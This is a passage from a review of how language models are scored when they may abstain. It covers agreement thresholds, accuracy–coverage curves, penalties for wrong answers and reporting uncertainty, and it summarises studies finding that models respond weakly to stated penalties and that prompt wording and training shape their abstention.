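| 0.4 | 100% | 72.5% |
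| 0.6 | 90% | 76.1% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 81.3% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 88.0% |

If the evaluator skipped questions at random, the curve would be a flat line, with accuracy at about 72.5% for any coverage. The height of the actual curve above that line shows how much the agreement share helps. A perfect filter would reach 100% accuracy at a coverage of 72.5%. To compare two filters on the same model, the evaluator should compare their accuracy at the same coverage.

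The curve also gives the score at any penalty. The average mark per question is

coverage × (accuracy − (1 − accuracy) × L).

With a penalty of 1, accepting only unanimous answers gives an average score of 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.38 per question, or 76 marks on 200 questions. This threshold has the highest accuracy but not the highest score, since thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 both give 94 marks.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) use such a curve to test skipping based on entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. They drew five samples at temperature 0.7 from two OpenAI models and two Claude models on 130 prompts. Lowering the entropy limit makes the counted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them.

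Five samples give a very coarse curve. On a four-option question, five samples can split in only six ways, from 5–0 to 2–1–1–1, so an entropy limit gives at most six points. The agreement share gives at most four, because it counts only the most common answer and so treats splits such as 3–2 and 3–1–1 as equal. Arana and colleagues argue that this is enough for most purposes, because the most informative difference is between full agreement and any disagreement. That may be true for ranking answers, but an evaluator who needs a particular break-even probability may find no threshold close to it.

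The signal was also much weaker on multiple-choice questions than overall. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.963 for instructions with a checkable format, such as listing three colours as a JSON array, but only 0.656 for MMLU questions, so a curve for those questions alone would probably rise slowly.

### Accuracy on answered questions alone

The accuracy of the counted answers means little without the coverage, because an evaluator can usually raise it by skipping more questions. Studies of skipping often report this accuracy as their main result. The results below for the two Llama models, at temperature 1.0 on MMLU-Redux under the 9-of-10 rule, show how misleading it can be.

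| Model | Accuracy of counted answers | Coverage | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Marks with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 11% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 94% | 78 | 16 | 62 |

Counting only the questions each model answered, the small model's accuracy is 11 points higher. But it answered only about one question in nine, and the large model gave nearly eight times as many right answers. The small model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 4.5. At penalties that high, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is more than 82%.

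The opposite convention, in which a skip counts as a wrong answer, is also common. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a comparison of 25 model configurations on 58 benchmarks, accuracy counts skips and failed outputs as incorrect, while the calibration measures use only valid responses. Both choices are reasonable, but readers need to know about them because a model that skips every hard question could have low accuracy and excellent calibration in the same table. Accuracy calculated this way also can't show any benefit from skipping, since a skip scores the same as a mistake.

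The simplest way to avoid both problems is to publish the numbers of right, wrong and skipped answers. Readers can then calculate accuracy with either denominator, and the score under any penalty for wrong answers.

### What to report

The score also needs an uncertainty interval, which the evaluator can calculate with a bootstrap. They draw a set of the original size at random from the test's questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After doing this 1,000 times, as Arana and colleagues did for their AUROC values, they use the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They should keep all the samples for each question together when drawing, because repeated samples of one question should not count as independent questions.

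To see whether a threshold helped, the evaluator should calculate the score with and without it on each redrawn set and take the difference. Comparing separate intervals for the two scores would exaggerate the uncertainty, since most questions get the same mark either way.

These intervals can be wide. Arana and colleagues had 130 prompts per model, and the interval for GPT-4o's AUROC ran from 0.514 to 0.768. In the example with 200 questions, a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 1 give 94 marks, with an approximate 95% interval from 74 to 114. The gain over counting every answer is 4 marks, with an interval from −10 to 18, so the test is too small to show whether the threshold helps.

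The table lists what a report should include, with entries for that example. The details of the set-up are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Samples | Five per question, fixed in advance |
| Temperature | 0.7 |
| Extraction rule | Last phrase of the form "Answer: B"; invalid outputs stay in the total; no invalid outputs occurred |
| Threshold | 4 of 5, chosen on 300 separate questions |
| Coverage | 75% (122 right, 28 wrong, 50 skipped) |
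| Scores out of 200 | 122 with no penalty, 112.7 with a penalty of 1/3, 94 with a penalty of 1 (main score), 38 with a penalty of 3 |
| Score with every answer counted | 90 with a penalty of 1 |
| 95% intervals | 74 to 114 for the main score; −10 to 18 for the gain from the threshold |

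## Do models abstain when wrong answers cost marks?

When a prompt states the marking scheme and allows abstaining, the model itself selects which questions to skip. On JEEBench, such a prompt lowered GPT-4's score. In later experiments on dozens of models, most abstained on some questions, but the wording of the prompt usually affected how often they abstained far more than the size of the penalty did.

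### A small penalty

*Check The Scoreboard* tested 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The prompt told the model to pick a letter or abstain "if you are not confident", and stated the classic penalty of 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer to a question with k options.

OpenAI's GPT models rarely abstained. They had six of the ten lowest abstention rates on both ARC and MMLU, and six of the eight lowest on SuperGPQA. Command R+, an open-weight model from Cohere, abstained most on all three tests. Most models abstained more on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three, than on ARC or MMLU.

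On ARC, the rank correlation between scores with and without negative marking was 0.94, about the same as the 0.93 found when only the wording of the ordinary prompt changed.

Rarely abstaining is the right policy under this rule, because a random guess scores at least as well on average as abstaining. On MMLU, a model that answered every question with accuracy a would score (4a − 1)/3 marks per question. The table compares this estimate with the marks four of the models earned.

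| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Estimate if it answered everything | Actual marks per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9% | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7% | 0.823 | 0.767 |
| Command R+ | 75.1% | 0.668 | 0.618 |

Of the 31 models, 17 scored below their estimates and 14 above, so the option to abstain gave no consistent benefit. The new prompt also changed some models' answers. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.21 marks above its estimate, but its accuracy without a penalty was 69% with one wording and 79% with another.

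### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

To find out whether models respond to the stakes, an evaluator has to vary the penalty and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the break-even probability ranged from 9% to 99%.

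Abstention rates, accuracy and stated confidence all stayed nearly flat over this range. The researchers then instructed the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, and to write ABSTAIN if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

They also tried ignoring the models' own decisions about whether to answer, instead counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the break-even probability. The table shows average scores for penalties of 10 and above. Each score is the average mark per question divided by 1 + L, where L is the penalty, so at a penalty of 10, a score of −0.5 means an average loss of 5.5 marks per question. Leaving every question blank scores 0.

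| Test and model | Model decides | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HLE: GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| HLE: GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| HLE: Gemini-3-Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPQA: GPT-5-mini | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPQA: GPT-5-nano | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPQA: DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | −0.107 | 0.002 |

The threshold greatly reduced the losses, but probably because it left almost every question unanswered. On HLE, all ten models still scored below zero, so leaving every question blank would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence averaged only 51%, so few of its answers can have reached a threshold above 90%. Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, so more of its wrong answers passed the threshold. On GPQA, no model scored above 0.007.

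### Experiments in which the stakes mattered

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that models responded only slightly to the marks. They tested six closed models from 2024 on MedQA, MMLU and GPQA, with penalties of 1/8, 1/4, 4 and 8. Their prompt listed answering and refusing as options and told the model to score as high as possible. Stating the marks slightly raised the average score on all three tests under the two large penalties, but slightly lowered the average under the two small ones.

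In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a mark, so the best policy was always to refuse. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a bare gamble among four choices, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently identify a bad bet, but they usually didn't apply this when answering questions.

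Splitting the task into three requests helped. The first asked for an answer, the second for the model's confidence in it, and the third for a decision based on the marks. The table gives the average score per question across the six models with a penalty of 8.

| Test | Marks not stated | Marks stated | Three requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
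| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

Putting the same three steps in one prompt gave no consistent gain. Even with separate requests, a model could still make the wrong decision. In one output, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 marks and chose to answer. In another, a model with the same confidence refused to answer because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. When penalties were small, using three requests lowered the average score. On GPQA with a penalty of 1/4, it fell from 0.346 to 0.304.

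The reward for abstaining can matter more than the penalty for a mistake. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions and offered marks for the reply "I don't know". After each abstention, the model had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check which answers it had withheld. If a right answer earns R marks, a wrong one loses W and abstaining earns A, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (W + A)/(R + W). The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a test with many questions about little-known people and things.

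| Marks for right, wrong, abstaining | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed how often the model abstained, although it should then have answered only when practically certain. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 marks made it abstain much more often. It should always have abstained at that reward, because an answer could earn at most 1 mark, but it still answered 68% of the questions it could answer correctly. The appendix lists the address of a different model, GPT-5.5, for these runs, so it is unclear which of the two produced the results.

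Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response in the case study for their *Nature* article. The accompanying code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, runs four frontier models on all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, with different instructions about abstaining. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), all four models abstained more as the stated confidence target rose, but still too little at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, where they all scored below a model that always abstains.

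Models can also abstain too much. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the prompt told it to answer if it was at least 10% confident.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the prompts. The RiskEval prompt includes ABSTAIN in the list of marks but then has the instruction "provide your best answer", which encourages answering. Wu and colleagues presented refusal as an equal option. Kalai and colleagues stated the confidence target itself, so the model did not have to work it out from a penalty. Zong and colleagues gave marks for abstaining, which may hint that abstaining is welcome, whatever the number of marks.

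The questions differ too. On GSM8K, most of the models in RiskEval answered more than 95% of the questions correctly, so there was little reason to abstain until the penalty was very high. On SimpleQA and PopQA, an unfamiliar name may be a clear sign that the model lacks the fact. Hard multiple-choice questions give no such sign, and one option always looks best. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

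The studies also differ in their models, as RiskEval used mainly smaller and faster ones, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash, while Kalai and colleagues used frontier models. No experiment has run the same models on all these prompts and tests, so it is hard to separate the effects of wording, questions and models.

### Naming the reply and obeying the threshold

In a November 2026 study, Moon separated the effect of wording from that of the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), one from each of three post-training stages in four model families. Moon asked them 500 short factual questions under the *Nature* article's rule, which gives credit for abstaining.

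In half the runs, the prompt included an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a target of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained. The last four rows are models that Moon tested in addition to the main 12.

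| Model | No rule | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 | Extra line, no rule | Extra line, 0.5 | Extra line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 52 | 90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

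An abstention rate of 93% cannot rise much, but this does not fully explain the target's small effect, because the rates for Mistral-7B and Phi-4 could have risen much further and still changed by 3 points or less. Other changes of wording had larger effects than the target. Without the extra line, two paraphrases of the rule at 0.75 gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when it did not know the answer, with no target, gave 55%.

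With the extra line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions and were right on 81% to 84% of those, compared with 35% to 61% when the prompt told them never to abstain. They tended to answer questions they were more likely to get right, but they used much the same cutoff for every target. At 0.5, that cutoff was far too cautious, since answering many more questions would have raised their scores. At 0.9, it was not cautious enough, because answers that are right 81% of the time score less on average than the 0.9 credit for abstaining.

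### Tests of whether a model follows the threshold

To test whether a model follows the rule, an evaluator has to run the same questions at several penalties and compare the decisions, because an abstention rate at one penalty is not enough. If the model's belief about an answer stays the same, it should never abstain at a target of 0.5 and then answer at 0.9. In Moon's study, which used five targets, models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for a single model. Random variation or a change in the model's beliefs could explain some of these reversals. Passing this test does not prove that a model follows the target, since a model that always abstains would also pass.

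A control prompt that offers the option to abstain but states no marks shows how much abstention comes from the offer alone. For the 12 models, this control gave 54% with the extra line.

In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer when the target is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule exactly. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and the answer, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle gambles better when no question is attached.

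Models that pass this test may still not follow instructions elsewhere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates on real questions by only about 3 points.

The evaluator should also ask for a best guess after each abstention, to check whether the model is leaving out the questions it would get wrong. A model that abstained at random on 40% of the questions would withhold about 40% of both its right and its wrong answers. With the full I-CALM prompt, which adds a request for confidence and some principles about honesty, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. The model chose well which questions to skip, but this result does not show that it would change its cutoff if the marks changed.

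The result can depend on what counts as abstaining. Without the extra line, 12.7% of the replies in Moon's study declared an abstention in the first sentence. Another 7.7% did not, but the model grading the replies judged that they gave no answer. For one reasoning model, the two ways of counting gave abstention rates of 1% and 20%. Asking models to reply with a fixed word such as ABSTAIN avoids most of this uncertainty, but naming the word may itself raise the abstention rate.

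### Penalties as training rewards

Developers can also use the marks as rewards during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0. If the model is right 30% of the time on a question, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training pushes it to abstain. If a wrong answer loses only a third of a mark, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 × ⅓ ≈ 0.07 on average, so training pushes it to answer.

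A model that follows every stated penalty would therefore have to answer some questions when the penalty is low and abstain from the same questions when it is high, even if nothing else in the prompt changes. With penalties from one third to 9, the break-even probability runs from 25% to 90%. The model should always abstain if its chance of being right is 5% and always answer if it is 95%, so it can learn why the penalty matters only from questions where its chance falls between the two limits. A model that usually either is confident of the answer or has little idea will see few such questions.

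Training can also collapse into constant abstention. If a model gets most questions wrong at first, abstaining on everything quickly becomes the better policy. Once every output abstains, all outputs earn the same reward, so the model can no longer learn from comparing them which questions it should have answered. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning ended this way.

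According to Moon's review, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the target in the prompt, but its decisions stayed insensitive to it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that one model trained to handle several penalties responded only weakly to them. Models they trained separately for each penalty beat an outside threshold at high penalties. A developer who knows the penalty for a mistake in advance may therefore do well to train a model for that penalty alone.

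Moon tried a simpler training method that uses examples of the right decision instead of rewards. The examples trained OLMo 3 7B to answer a trivia question only if its estimated chance of being right was above a stated target, either 0.5 or 0.9. After training, the model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an easier target that was not used in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%. One likely reason is that answering was the right decision for only 3.3% of the training questions at 0.9, so the model learned little more than to abstain at that target.

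Training on four targets worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a target of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions were almost always consistent across targets. It still scored no better than a blank test at 0.75. Moon trained this version only once and used 50% more examples, so the gain may not come entirely from the extra targets.

The learned caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions answered at the 0.75 target from 1% to over 93% for the first version, and to 93% for the second. Training Qwen2.5-7B the same way on two targets gave a better result. In a single run, its score at the 0.75 target rose from −0.054 to 0.088 marks per question, with a penalty of 3 marks for each wrong answer.

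### A threshold outside the model

Applying the threshold outside the model avoids relying on the model to follow it. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers, however the model responds to the number in the prompt.

Moon compared such a threshold with the extra line in the prompt, using the same 12 models and 500 questions. The threshold used P(True), recalibrated on labelled questions from the same tests. In the table, a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns the target. Scores are average marks above those for a blank test.

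| Target | Answered, extra line | Answered, outside threshold | Score, extra line | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it resulted in more answered questions. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both scores were very close to the score of a blank test.

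These gains depend on having suitable labelled questions, and enough of them. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, the result was worse than a blank test at 0.75 and worse than the extra line. When the threshold was set on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the extra line at 0.5. In a separate test with OLMo 3 7B, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat a blank test at 0.75, but 200 were enough.

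An outside threshold is sometimes better than a prompt at choosing which answers to keep, and sometimes worse. Zong and colleagues compared the I-CALM prompt with a threshold on stated confidence, set so that both gave the same number of answers on PopQA. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers were wrong with the threshold and 36% with the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, 57% were wrong with the threshold and 52% with the prompt, and for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite the figures were almost equal. However, the evaluator can adjust the threshold to suit any penalty, whereas the size of the effect of changing the prompt is uncertain.

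An agreement threshold has the same advantage and also works when the model's stated confidence is close to 100% for every answer. None of the comparisons above tested it against the model's own abstentions. An evaluator could run both methods on the same questions and compare their marks at each penalty, using a blank test and a run that counts every answer as baselines.

### Open-weight and closed models

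The evidence does not show that having open weights makes a model more or less likely to abstain. In *Check The Scoreboard*, the closed GPT models abstained least and the open-weight Command R+ most, but they also differ greatly in ability, and a stronger model has less reason to abstain. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, abstained more than most of the company's closed models. RiskEval included five closed and five open-weight models, and abstention rates in both groups barely changed as the penalty rose.

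A model's size may affect how much it responds to the target. In three of the families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. On another set of short factual questions, four of Moon's small models did not abstain detectably more at a target of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the target rose. But the frontier models were also trained differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

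Training can greatly affect how often models of about the same size abstain. At a target of 0.9 without the extra line, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 68% of questions and OLMo 2 7B on 5%. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 59% and Qwen3-8B on 5%. Because the gaps within these open-weight families are so wide, a comparison of a few open and closed models could show either group abstaining more, depending on which models it included.

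Newer closed models abstain on some tests, as Gemini 4 Carbon did on AA-Omniscience. But that benchmark does not vary the penalty for wrong answers, so its results cannot show whether the model would answer fewer questions as the penalty rises.
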